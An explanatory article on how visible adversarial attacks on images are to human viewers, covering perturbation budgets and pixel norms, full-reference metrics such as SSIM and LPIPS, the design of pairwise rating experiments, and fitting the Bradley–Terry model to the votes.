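# How visible adversarial attacks on images are to people: pairwise comparison and Bradley–Terry ranking

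## Adversarial attacks and the usual measures of how much they change an image

An adversarial attack alters an input to a machine-learning model so that the model's output changes as the attacker wants. When the input is an image, the attack changes its pixel values, usually by small amounts. For example, an attack may cause a program that labels photographs to mislabel a panda, or cause a program that grades picture quality to give a picture a grade it does not deserve. Papers on such attacks commonly state that people will not notice the alteration, and commonly support this with a formula for the distance between the altered pixels and the original ones. A more direct test, which few studies have used to rank attacks, is to show people two attacked versions of the same picture, ask which looks cleaner, and turn the votes into one score per attack with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical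 method for ranking items from paired choices.

### The perturbation and its budget

A colour photograph in the usual 8-bit format has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation is the attacked image minus the original, so if the attack changes a value from 120 to 122, the perturbation there is +2. Attackers keep the perturbation small by setting a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which limits its size under a chosen measure. The most common measure is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 2 lets every value in the image change by up to 2 in either direction. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 2/255.

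Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack that fits on one line, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Its target is a classifier, a model that assigns a label to an image. Engineers train a classifier by reducing its loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. An attacker who can inspect the model computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if the value rose slightly. FGSM keeps only the direction:

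$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, θ the model's parameters and *J* the loss. The attack adds ε where the gradient is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. The attacker then clips the result to the valid range (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019), so a value already at 255 cannot rise further.

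The attack can ignore the size of the gradient and use only its sign because, when the only limit is on the largest single change, the attacker does best by changing every pixel value by the full amount allowed, ε. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the damage with a simple linear model, which multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude *m*, the sum moves by ε*mn*. The effect therefore grows with the number of values, even though no value changes by more than ε, and even a modest 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values. In their demonstration on a photograph, they used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network converts pixel values to real numbers.

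*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest perturbation that works, and mentions a refinement that takes several smaller steps. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), a larger budget ε makes FGSM more likely to cause misclassification but also makes the change easier for a human to detect. An attack can therefore be made less visible by weakening it, so comparing how attacks look means little without knowing how well each one worked.

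### Classifiers and quality metrics as targets

The other kind of target is a model that predicts how good an image looks. Full-reference metrics compare the altered image with the original, reduced-reference metrics use the altered image and some features of the original, and no-reference metrics use the altered image alone. According to *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023), no-reference metrics can be used most widely but generally agree less well with human ratings than metrics that have access to the original.

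Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2024), in *IOI*, define an attack on a quality metric as a modification that changes the predicted score without much effect on the quality people perceive. FGSM carries over almost unchanged. The attacker replaces the classifier's loss with the metric's own score *M* and moves each pixel value in the direction that raises it. Since there is no label to flip, success is a matter of degree, and they measure it by relative gain:

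$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{M(\text{attacked}) - M(\text{original})}{\text{range of } M}$$

If an attack lifts a picture from 55 to 70 on a metric that runs from 0 to 100, the relative gain is 0.15.

Public benchmarks use quality metrics to rank programs that compress, enlarge or generate video, and a developer could cheat by building an attack into such a program to raise its ranking. Benchmark organisers usually publish their methods and metrics, so the developer would often have the access needed to compute gradients. Shumitskaya and colleagues observe that publishing human comparisons beside the computed scores can expose such cheating. They cite a 2021 comparison of video encoders in which the ranking by a learned metric, VMAF, differed from the ranking by viewers. The difference alone does not prove that anyone cheated, since a metric can also be wrong when nobody has attacked it.

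Whether people can see a perturbation matters more when the target is an image quality model than when it is a classifier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that most perturbations in classification research leave the subject of the picture intact even when people can see them. A picture of a panda with visible noise still shows a panda, so the correct label doesn't change. But visible noise will probably make the picture look worse, which changes the correct quality score. If an attack lowers the predicted score and leaves visible noise, the metric may simply be responding to the noise. An attack that raises the score while visibly damaging the picture does expose an error in the metric, but it is a poor way to cheat when viewers also judge the picture.

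### Pixel norms

To state a budget, or to report how far an attack went, researchers need a formula for the size of a perturbation. The usual choice is an Lp norm, a family of formulas computed from pixel differences alone. For a perturbation with entries δ₁, …, δₙ, the norm for a positive number *p* is

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 2, this is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, treated as points with *n* coordinates. Squaring makes one large difference count for more than many small ones with the same total. As *p* grows without limit, the result approaches the largest single difference, which is the L∞ norm and the quantity FGSM holds to ε. L0, which the formula doesn't cover, is the number of entries that changed, regardless of how much. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel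 p-Norm?*, count individual colour values, whereas Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, refer to the number of pixels. For a colour image, the two counts can differ by a factor of three.

For all of these norms, a smaller number means the changed image is closer to the original, and zero means the two are identical. None of them depends on where in the image the changes fall, so shuffling the entries of a perturbation across the image would leave every Lp norm the same.

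### Full-reference metrics

The oldest full-reference metric in common use is a norm in other units. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared pixel differences, and so equals the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts it on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means the two images are closer, and identical images have infinite PSNR. For images of a fixed size, PSNR gives the same information as the L2 norm. It can give even less for FGSM, because if the attack changes every value by the full budget ε, PSNR depends only on ε. It is then about 48 dB for a budget of one level and 30 dB for eight, whatever the image.

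SSIM, the structural similarity index, came from dissatisfaction with this. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, reasoned that human vision is adapted to extract structure from a scene, and that a metric should penalise loss of structure more than a change of lighting. SSIM takes both images and compares them through a small window that slides across the picture, 11 by 11 pixels in their version. In each window it compares average brightness, then contrast (the spread of values around the average), then the pattern that remains after removing both. In its usual form the product of the three comparisons is

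$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

where μ is the mean in each image's window, σ² the variance, σ_xy the covariance between the two windows, and the constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. Averaging over all windows gives one number for the picture. Higher means closer, and only identical images reach the maximum of 1. Wang and colleagues illustrated the difference from MSE by altering one photograph of boats in five ways, each with an MSE of 210. A uniform shift in brightness had an SSIM of 0.99, while heavy JPEG compression had 0.69.

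VIF (visual information fidelity) is the amount of information about the scene that a viewer could extract from the distorted copy, divided by the amount they could extract from the original. To estimate these amounts, Sheikh and Bovik, in *Image Information and Visual Quality*, model the original as a signal with the statistics of natural scenes, and the distortion as a channel that weakens the signal and adds noise. They then add a further fixed noise to represent the imperfection of the eye and brain. VIF is 0 when the distortion destroys all the information and 1 for an exact copy, so higher ordinarily means closer to the original. However, Sheikh and Bovik explain on their project page that a noise-free increase in contrast pushes VIF above 1, which they intend as a sign that the picture has improved. A VIF of 1.10 therefore does not mean that an image is closer to the original than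 one with a VIF of 1.00.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images using a neural network's internal responses instead of a hand-made formula. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Both images pass through a network, typically one trained to classify photographs. At several layers, the procedure takes the network's responses at each position, scales them to a common length, multiplies each channel by a weight, and computes the squared difference between the two images. It then averages these differences over positions and adds up the layers. The result is a distance, so lower values mean the images are closer, and identical images score 0. The researchers fitted the weights to people's votes on which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. The distortions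 were noise, blur, compression, warping and the output of image-processing networks. They did not include adversarial attacks, so how well LPIPS works for those has to be tested.

### Two perturbations of equal size

A small calculation shows how much a single number can leave out about a change to an image. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. One perturbation changes every value by one level up or down, as FGSM does at a budget of 1. Another changes only five pixels, but shifts all three channels of each by 100 levels. When *s* values change, all by the same amount *a*, Sen and colleagues give the Lp norm as *a* times the *p*-th root of *s*.

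| Measure | Every value changed by 1 level | Five pixels changed by 100 levels |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (values changed) | 150,528 | 15 |
| L2 | 388.0 | 387.3 |
| L∞ | 1 | 100 |
| PSNR | 48.13 dB | 48.15 dB |

The two versions have nearly the same L2 distance and PSNR, but there is no reason to expect them to look alike. A change of one level everywhere is a very faint grain or tint. Five pixels that change by 100 levels are specks, which people might notice at once on a clear sky, though gravel or foliage could hide them (an effect called visual masking). The change everywhere is smaller by L∞, while the five-pixel change is smaller by L0, so the choice between these norms determines which perturbation counts as small.

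SSIM does not reliably measure how visible the five altered pixels are either. Each pixel falls inside at most 121 of the sliding windows, so the five together affect at most 605 of roughly 50,000 windows. Even if SSIM fell to zero in all 605, the average for the image would remain near 0.99. In their work on attacks against quality models, Zhang and colleagues make the more general point that images at exactly the same distance from an original, by an existing full-reference metric, may differ drastically in quality.

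### Detection, quality and realism

"Visible" is a loose word, and studies of attacks often use it without separating whether people can detect the change, whether the image looks worse, and whether it looks real.

In a detection task, a rater sees the original and the altered image, together or in turn, and reports whether they are the same. These answers are right or wrong, so researchers can use them to estimate a just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change that raters detect at a stated rate above chance. Judgements of quality are preferences and have no correct answer in that sense. The LPIPS paper by Zhang and colleagues tested detection and relative judgement in separate trials. In the relative-judgement trials, people chose which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. In the detection trials, they saw two patches for a second each and said whether they were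 the same.

A noticeable change to an image doesn't always lower its quality, and photo editing often improves it. Among the boat pictures of Wang and colleagues is a contrast-stretched copy that anyone can tell from the original and that still looks very good. Realism differs from both visibility and quality, because the viewer may have nothing to compare the image with. A sharp photograph of a green sky looks false despite its high quality, while a grainy, low-quality snapshot can look entirely real. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, mentions attackers who might post a natural-looking image, such as an advertisement or a sticker, to fool a system. Whether such an image also fools bystanders depends on how realistic it looks, and its distance from an original matters little.

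Asking raters which of two versions of an image looks cleaner measures relative quality. Raters can clearly prefer one attacked image over another when both are obviously damaged, or be unable to choose between two that both differ noticeably from the original.

### Why ask people at all

The common reason for wanting an attack to be imperceptible is that someone might be checking the images. Sen and colleagues describe an inspector who removes suspicious items before they reach the classifier. If the inspector is a person, the attack succeeds only if that person doesn't find the image suspicious, and they may well never have seen the original. Salamati and colleagues give the more basic reason that an adversarial example is supposed to be one that people find easy and the machine gets wrong, which assumes that the altered image still looks the same to people.

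Borji disputes the assumption that a person inspects each image. A system that handles millions of images has no one checking every input, and an attacker can wait until nobody is looking, so he thinks models should withstand visible changes too. He seems right about which attacks are dangerous, at least for unattended classifiers. His argument is weaker for attacks on quality metrics, which are partly meant to avoid visible damage. Calling a perturbation imperceptible is also still a claim about human viewers, and it may be false however dangerous the attack is.

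For years few researchers checked whether pixel norms match human judgement. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks, half of those because earlier papers had done so. Later human studies, including their own, found that the norms match human judgement poorly. Researchers can ask people instead, but people do not find it easy to put a number on how different two images look. Salamati and colleagues note that people are better at stating a preference, which is all a paired comparison requires.

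## Setting up the comparison: matching the attacks and running the trials

Weakening an attack makes it harder to see, so an attack can win a comparison just because the experimenter ran it at low strength. Before the trials, the experimenter has to decide whether to match the attacks by perturbation budget, success rate, effect on the target model, computing time, or some combination of these.

### What to hold equal

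Giving every attack the same ε is the easiest option, since most attacks take ε as an input. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) includes a study that does this with attacks on models that take both images and text. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at ε = 16. The researchers told them that exactly half of the images were perturbed, although all 40 were, and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the remaining two, so the attacks differed greatly in visibility despite having the same ε. These percentages only show relative visibility, because picking 20 of 40 images makes the four rates average about 50% however visible the attacks are.

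Attacks with equal ε can still differ in how well they work, so one that hardly affects the model could rank as the least visible.

When the target is a classifier, the experimenter can instead raise the strength of each attack until all of them fool the model on the same share of images. This requires a rule for what counts as success. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial examples using only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Otherwise an attack could get credit for leaving a misclassified image unchanged. The model's confidence in the wrong label also matters, since making it nearly certain usually takes a larger perturbation than just changing the label. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2020) ran both of its attacks until the classifier gave the wrong label with a certainty of 0.99. Even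 with equal success rates, two attacks may fail on different images, so raters should compare them only on images where both succeeded.

For attacks on a quality metric, it is natural to match the relative gain, as Shumitskaya and colleagues did separately for each clip. Matching only the average gain would be looser, because one attack could then get most of its gain from a few pictures and leave the others nearly unchanged.

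Computing time matters when an attack has to run inside a fast process, such as a video encoder. Many attacks can achieve the same effect with less visible damage if they take several small steps, so a strict time limit puts them at a disadvantage. In their main comparison, Shumitskaya and colleagues allowed each attack one step. On still images, their own attack, IOI, had an average SSIM of 0.950, against 0.872 for an earlier attack by Korhonen and You. With ten steps, the earlier attack scored higher, at 0.974 against 0.965, and the LPIPS ranking also reversed. The extra steps may not fully explain the reversal, because the ten-step runs also aimed for a higher relative gain. These scores were computed rather than taken from people's votes. The time for one step also varied between attacks, from 0.025 seconds per image for FGSM to 10.38 seconds for AdvJND, which first estimates how much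 each part of the image can change without people noticing.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose attacks A and B both raise a quality metric, and we know what share of viewers would notice each version.

| Version | ε | Steps | Relative gain | Viewers who notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 20% |
| A | 12 | 1 | 0.15 | 70% |
| A | 4 | 10 | 0.15 | 25% |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.15 | 40% |
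| B | 3 | 10 | 0.15 | 30% |

When both attacks use one step and an ε of 4, A looks cleaner (20% against 40% for B). When both use one step and are matched at a gain of 0.15 instead, A needs an ε of 12, and B looks cleaner (40% against 70% for A). With ten steps and the same gain, A looks cleaner again. All three comparisons are legitimate, but "viewers preferred A" means little unless the experimenter reports which comparison was used.

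Researchers can also match the attacks on visibility and compare how often they fool the classifier. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge seven types of attack, each at several strengths. With such data, researchers can find the strength at which each attack is equally noticeable, then see which one fools the classifier most often. This suits someone who wants to know how dangerous unnoticed attacks can be. For ranking attacks by how they look, I think matching them on their effect on the target is the better default, because it shows how visible each attack is when it achieves a given result.

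### One trial, step by step

Göpfert and colleagues chose source images for the trials by drawing 20 categories at random from a standard collection of photographs and then four photographs from each, which keeps researchers from picking pictures that favor their own attack. The mix of images also affects the votes. Because of visual masking, a set full of foliage would produce nearly even votes, while a set of clear skies would make the same attacks seem to differ widely in visibility.

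The experimenter then runs two attacks on that source and shows the two results. If the pictures came from different sources, a rater might vote for the prettier scene. But when each pair shares a source, no vote compares one scene with another. Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020) note in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* that quality scores are less accurate without comparisons across scenes. The loss of accuracy is smaller when the aim is to rank attacks and each attack appears on every source, but the experimenter still can't tell from the votes whether the worst attack on one picture looks better than the best attack on another.

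Which version appears on the left, or first, should be random. Some raters favour one side when they are unsure, so an attack that always appeared on that side would collect extra votes. With random placement, raters still have this bias, but the extra votes are spread over all the attacks. This somewhat weakens the measured preferences without favouring any attack. Göpfert and colleagues also randomised the order of the answer buttons for each participant.

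**Showing or withholding the original.** If raters can see the original, the experimenter can ask which version is closer to it, as in the LPIPS study. Any departure then counts against an attack, including one that makes the picture more attractive. Without the original, raters can only judge how good each version looks, and an attack that adds a little contrast might win. The original can also be one of the images being compared. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022), 531 people chose the better image in each pair, and they preferred compressed images that had not been preprocessed to raise a quality metric. Including the unaltered image in the ranking shows whether people prefer it to even the best attack.

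When two images are shown side by side, raters can look back and forth between the same spot in both. This works less well for video, because nobody can watch two clips closely at once and each gets only half the width of the screen. Shumitskaya and colleagues showed their clips one after the other, which lets each clip fill the screen but means the rater has to remember the first while watching the second. They therefore allowed replays, and they preloaded the clips to avoid stutter. With still images, a rater who can flip between two versions in exactly the same position will see small differences as flicker. This makes the test very sensitive, but it is quite unlike the way people normally look at pictures.

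**Time and zoom.** Display times vary widely. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) gave volunteers two seconds to view an attacked image next to its original. Göpfert and colleagues showed each pair for five seconds but gave people unlimited time to answer, while *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), a study of altered traffic signs, set no time limit. Two seconds is about right for testing what someone notices in passing. Someone whose job is to find tampered images would look longer and zoom in, which enlarges single pixels into visible blocks. A result from one setting is weak evidence about the other, so researchers should choose the setting that matches the viewers they expect.

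The wording of the question affects what raters look for. Shumitskaya and colleagues asked which video had better visual quality. "Which looks cleaner?" is narrower and draws attention to grain and specks, so raters may give less weight to a colour shift. "Which one has been tampered with?" leads them to search for anything odd. Instructions have a similar effect. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants first saw an example of a heavily perturbed image, which taught them what to look for and probably made them better at finding it than newcomers. Fazlija and colleagues word their recruitment texts to avoid priming people this way.

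A "can't choose" option spares raters from guessing when they see no difference, and Shumitskaya and colleagues included one. Without it, the guesses split about evenly over many trials, which adds noise but usually no bias. But a hesitant rater may choose the option when a forced answer would have been right more often than not, and some people use it much more readily than others. The experimenter also has to decide how the model should treat a tie.

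### Raters, screens and compression

Some votes in online studies come from people who click without looking. The standard remedy is to mix in verification pairs, where one version is obviously worse, and discard the answers of anyone who gets them wrong. In the study by Shumitskaya and colleagues, each person judged twelve pairs, two of them for verification. Two hundred people failed verification and 685 passed.

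Two checks are few enough to pass by luck, since someone guessing at random gets both right one time in four. If passing required two right answers and everyone who failed was guessing, roughly 67 other guessers would have passed, about a tenth of the 685. Their votes would pull the attacks' scores closer together without favouring any attack.

Using more checks filters out inattentive raters better. In *Toward Bridging the Simulated-to-Real Gap*, Köhler, Bätz and colleagues (2018) used trials of the same form to compare programs that enlarge images. Eight of the 50 pairs in each session were checks, and they allowed one mistake, since attentive people sometimes press the wrong button. Someone answering at random would pass only about 3.5% of the time. They discarded 16.8% of the votes. When they analyzed the data without using the checks to filter votes, raters disagreed with each other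 considerably more, which is good evidence that the discarded votes were mostly noise.

The experimenter should set the exclusion rule before seeing any results and base it only on the checks. Excluding people who disagree with the majority on the real pairs would make the raters appear to agree even if they didn't. *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology* (2023) describes a milder alternative called Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that estimates each rater's reliability and gives less weight to people who seem to answer at random.

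An obvious pair tests attention but not eyesight, so Fazlija and colleagues begin with a test for colour blindness. Their framework is for attacks that may change colours freely, and a colour-blind rater could miss a recoloured wall that most people would notice, making the attack seem less visible than it is. To pass, participants have to identify five images correctly, and those who fail still receive payment. A second check confirms that participants understand the task. Fazlija and colleagues also advise keeping the entry requirements secret, because people who know them may misreport their age or language to get in.

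Researchers have much less control over the screens. The people who rated Shumitskaya and colleagues' clips used screens from 360×800 to 3440×1440 pixels, while the clips measured 1280×720. On the smaller screens, a browser has to shrink the clip or cut part of it off. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which fades fine grain more than broad blotches, so attacks that produce fine grain may look less visible on small screens than they would at full size.

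Compression can also make matched attacks less equal. Sending uncompressed video to hundreds of browsers is impractical, so Shumitskaya and colleagues compressed every clip fairly lightly. But they had matched the attacks before this step, and compression can weaken an attack. It reduced the average gain of IOI, the only attack for which they measured this, from 14.6% to 12.2%. The clips people watched may therefore have differed more in their effect on the metric than the matching suggests. A careful design would match the attacks using the compressed files that raters receive.

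The trials can instead be run in a laboratory. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes recommendations for testing picture quality with human viewers, including BT.500 for television and P.910 for multimedia video, which cover conditions such as lighting and viewing distance. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) reports a study with similar controls, which tested attacks on face-swapping programs. Participants sat in the same room at a 27-inch monitor, saw each image for two seconds, and then had ten seconds to rate its artifacts from 1 to 5. Each person rated 100 images, a quarter of them unaltered.

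In a laboratory, everyone views the images on the same screen, so a difference between two phones can't be mistaken for a difference between two attacks. But laboratories handle far fewer people, and how an attack looks on one good monitor is weak evidence of how it looks on the screens most people own. I would trust the laboratory more for a claim that nobody can see a perturbation, because a poor screen can hide a perturbation that people would see on a better one.

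### How many pairs

With *k* attacks there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 ways to choose two of them. Since both versions in a trial come from the same source, *m* sources give

$$m \cdot \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Seven attacks make 21 pairs per source, and with twelve sources that comes to 252. Adding the original as an eighth competitor raises the number to 336. If versions from different sources could also meet, there would be 84 separate items and 3,486 pairs.

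Each pair needs several votes, because when raters disagree, one vote is weak evidence of their overall preference. Mikhailiuk and colleagues, citing the two ITU recommendations, write that researchers often regard 15 votes per pair as the minimum when they test every pair. For 252 pairs, that is 3,780 votes. Shumitskaya and colleagues, with seven sets of clips and twelve sources, had 685 raters who each judged ten real pairs. This gave 6,850 votes, or about 27 per pair if random assignment spread them evenly.

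In an incomplete design, each rater judges a small random selection of the 252 pairs, and the model combines the votes later. Köhler and colleagues covered 26,712 pairs this way, in 5,848 sessions of 50 pairs each. Some pairs can go without votes, as long as a chain of comparisons connects every attack to every other. If raters only compared A with B and C with D, no number of votes would show whether A looks better than C.

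An adaptive design goes further and uses the votes so far to decide which pair to show next. Once raters have preferred A to B in twenty trials out of twenty, one more vote on that pair will teach the experimenter almost nothing. Votes are worth more where the outcome is still in doubt. The method of Mikhailiuk and colleagues, ASAP, makes this precise. It keeps an estimated score and an uncertainty for each item, and for each candidate pair it works out how the estimates would change if the first item won and if the second won. It weighs the two changes by how likely each outcome currently seems:

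$$I_{ij} = P(i \succ j)\, D(\text{estimates if } i \text{ wins}) + P(j \succ i)\, D(\text{estimates if } j \text{ wins})$$

Here *P*(*i* ≻ *j*) is the estimated probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j*, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, taken between the new estimates and the current ones. A large *I* means the vote should be informative.

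If the program always picked the single best pair, some items would soon be compared much more often than others, and this imbalance made the scores worse in simulations. ASAP therefore picks a batch of pairs that connects all the items, so each item appears at least once. Batches also suit online work because many raters can judge the pairs at the same time.

In a simulation with 200 items, which form 19,900 pairs, ASAP reached the chosen accuracy after 7,065 comparisons, or 9.8 hours at five seconds each. The next best method needed 10,550 comparisons. Simpler methods based on sorting algorithms gave less accurate scores in tests with 20 items.

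ASAP's adaptive selection would save few comparisons with seven attacks of similar quality, which form only 21 pairs per source. In simulations where items had similar scores, ASAP compared all pairs about equally often, much as a complete design would. Adaptive selection would help more if one or two attacks were clearly worse than the rest, since raters could stop voting on them early.

It also tends to send raters the hardest pairs. *Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment* (2024) discusses a method that accounts for how reliable a judgement is likely to be, since people cannot judge reliably when the difference is too subtle. *Predictive Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (2023) also recommends adjusting the selection to how ambiguous the pairs are. This matters for attacks because some may be indistinguishable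 from each other. An experimenter should also avoid using a computed quality metric to guess which pairs are close, because the attacks may have distorted that metric.

### Other ways of asking

A same-or-different test can show whether people notice the perturbations at all, which pairwise trials can't because they only rank the attacks. Göpfert and colleagues had 35 people judge 240 pairs of images, made from 80 photographs, by clicking "Identical" or "Different". Each photograph appeared once beside an identical copy and once beside each of two attacked versions. One attack was the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps over the whole image. The other was their own variant, EbIM, which confines the changes to areas with a lot of local detail.

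Participants almost always clicked "Identical" when the two images really were identical. They did so less than half of the time for BIM and more than half for EbIM, and the difference between the attacks was very large. They still called EbIM pairs identical significantly less often than pairs that truly were, so some of them saw a difference at least some of the time. The tests by Göpfert and colleagues therefore don't support their conclusion that people do not perceive EbIM images as different from the originals. Comparing the rates with 50% is also not very meaningful. The right benchmark is the rate of "Identical" answers for identical pairs, because a person who sees no difference clicks "Identical" rather than guessing at random.

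When each attacked image is compared only with its original, the number of pairs grows much more slowly as attacks are added. Seven attacks on twelve source images need 84 attacked pairs and 12 identical ones, for a total of 96, while comparing the attacks with each other would take 252. But when the perturbations are strong, everyone may click "Different" for two attacks. The test then cannot rank them, although a direct comparison could still produce a clear preference.

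In an impairment rating, people see the original and the attacked image and grade the damage, typically from 1 to 5. The grades have verbal labels, so a rating describes how severe the damage is, which a pairwise vote does not. But people use such scales differently, and an undamaged image rarely ends up with the top grade. In *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), raters gave a clean image compared with itself an average of only 4.49 out of 5. An attack that scores 4.4 may therefore be almost invisible, but readers could not tell without that baseline. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) tested computed metrics against averaged ratings. Pairwise trials avoid the scale and are more sensitive to differences too small to change an image's grade.

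The remaining option is to show each image without its original, as an inspector with only the suspicious file would see it. Participants need to rate unaltered images here too, because even real images may not get full marks. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, participants rated real traffic signs 4.17 out of 5 for realism on average. Fazlija and colleagues define an attack as imperceptible if the average rating of its images for perceived modification is within a set tolerance of the average for the originals. They use a tolerance of 0.2.

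For yes-or-no answers, the equivalent is the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that people wrongly flag. In another study from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, participants labelled 50 images, half of them attacked, as perturbed or clean. They caught 42% of the attacked images at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8, but at ε = 8 they also mislabelled more of the clean ones. If people flag clean images nearly as often as attacked ones, they are mostly guessing, even if they catch many of the attacked images.

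A single-image test is easily spoiled by accident if participants see several versions of the same picture. In the *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* study, 330 people each judged 50 images, which were ten pictures shown clean and at four attack strengths. By the third or fourth version, a participant could compare the picture with earlier ones from memory, which a real inspector usually could not do.

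## From votes to scores: fitting the Bradley–Terry model

Pairwise trials produce a table of counts. Suppose raters compare three attacks, A, B and C, 20 times per pair, each time voting for the image that looks cleaner.

| | Votes over A | Votes over B | Votes over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| B | 6 | – | 15 | 21 |
| C | 2 | 5 | – | 7 |

A ranking by vote totals depends on how many trials each attack appeared in and which attacks it was compared with, and both will vary in an incomplete or adaptive design. Totals also don't directly show how often raters would choose attack A over attack C. The Bradley–Terry model handles both problems by giving each attack a score.

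### The model

If attack *i* has the score *s*ᵢ, the probability that a rater chooses it over attack *j* is

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator gives 1/(1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)), so the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when *s*ᵢ is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 95% when it is higher by 3. In these trials, a higher score means a cleaner-looking attack.

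Many papers write the same model with positive strengths, *p*ᵢ = e^*s*ᵢ:

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The ratio of two attacks' strengths is then the odds that the first wins a vote against the second. When an attack with strength 3 is compared with one with strength 1, it wins three votes for every one the other gets.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry suggested this formula in 1952. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) traces it back to at least 1929, when Ernst Zermelo published it with a method for computing the strengths. Sports statisticians use it to rate teams, and according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), it is also used to rank language models from people's preferences between their answers.

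Seven attacks form 21 pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model describes the preference probabilities for all of them with six free parameters. It can do this only because it assumes that the attacks lie on a single scale from worst-looking to cleanest. That assumption fails if, for example, raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Which scores fit best

The usual way to choose the scores is maximum likelihood, which means picking those that make the observed votes as probable as possible. Let *w*ᵢⱼ be the number of votes for *i* over *j*, *n*ᵢⱼ the number of trials between the two, and *W*ᵢ the total wins of *i*. If the votes are independent of each other, the probability of the whole table is the product of the probabilities of the single votes. Its logarithm is easier to handle because it turns the product into a sum:

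$$\ell = \sum_{i<j} \big[ w_{ij} \ln P(i \text{ over } j) + w_{ji} \ln P(j \text{ over } i) \big] = \sum_i W_i s_i - \sum_{i<j} n_{ij} \ln\big(e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}\big)$$

At the maximum, a small change in any one score leaves ℓ the same. Taking the derivative with respect to *s*ᵢ and setting it to zero gives

$$W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\, \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

The right-hand side is the expected number of votes that *i* wins under the model. So at the best-fitting scores, every attack's expected wins equal its observed wins.

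For the three attacks, with C's score set to 0, the solution is about 2.07 for A and 1.16 for B.

| Pair | Observed wins | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 14 (70%) | 14.24 (71%) |
| A over C | 18 (90%) | 17.76 (89%) |
| B over C | 15 (75%) | 15.24 (76%) |

The fit is off by about a quarter of a vote on each pair, but it matches each attack's total wins exactly. A's expected wins, for instance, are 14.24 + 17.76 = 32. No set of scores could match all three pairs at once, because the model multiplies odds along a chain. Odds of 14 to 6 for A over B and 15 to 5 for B over C imply 7 to 1 for A over C, but the raters voted 9 to 1. The fitted scores give A odds of 7.9 to 1 over C. The 60 votes are about 100,000 times more probable under these scores than if all three attacks were equally good.

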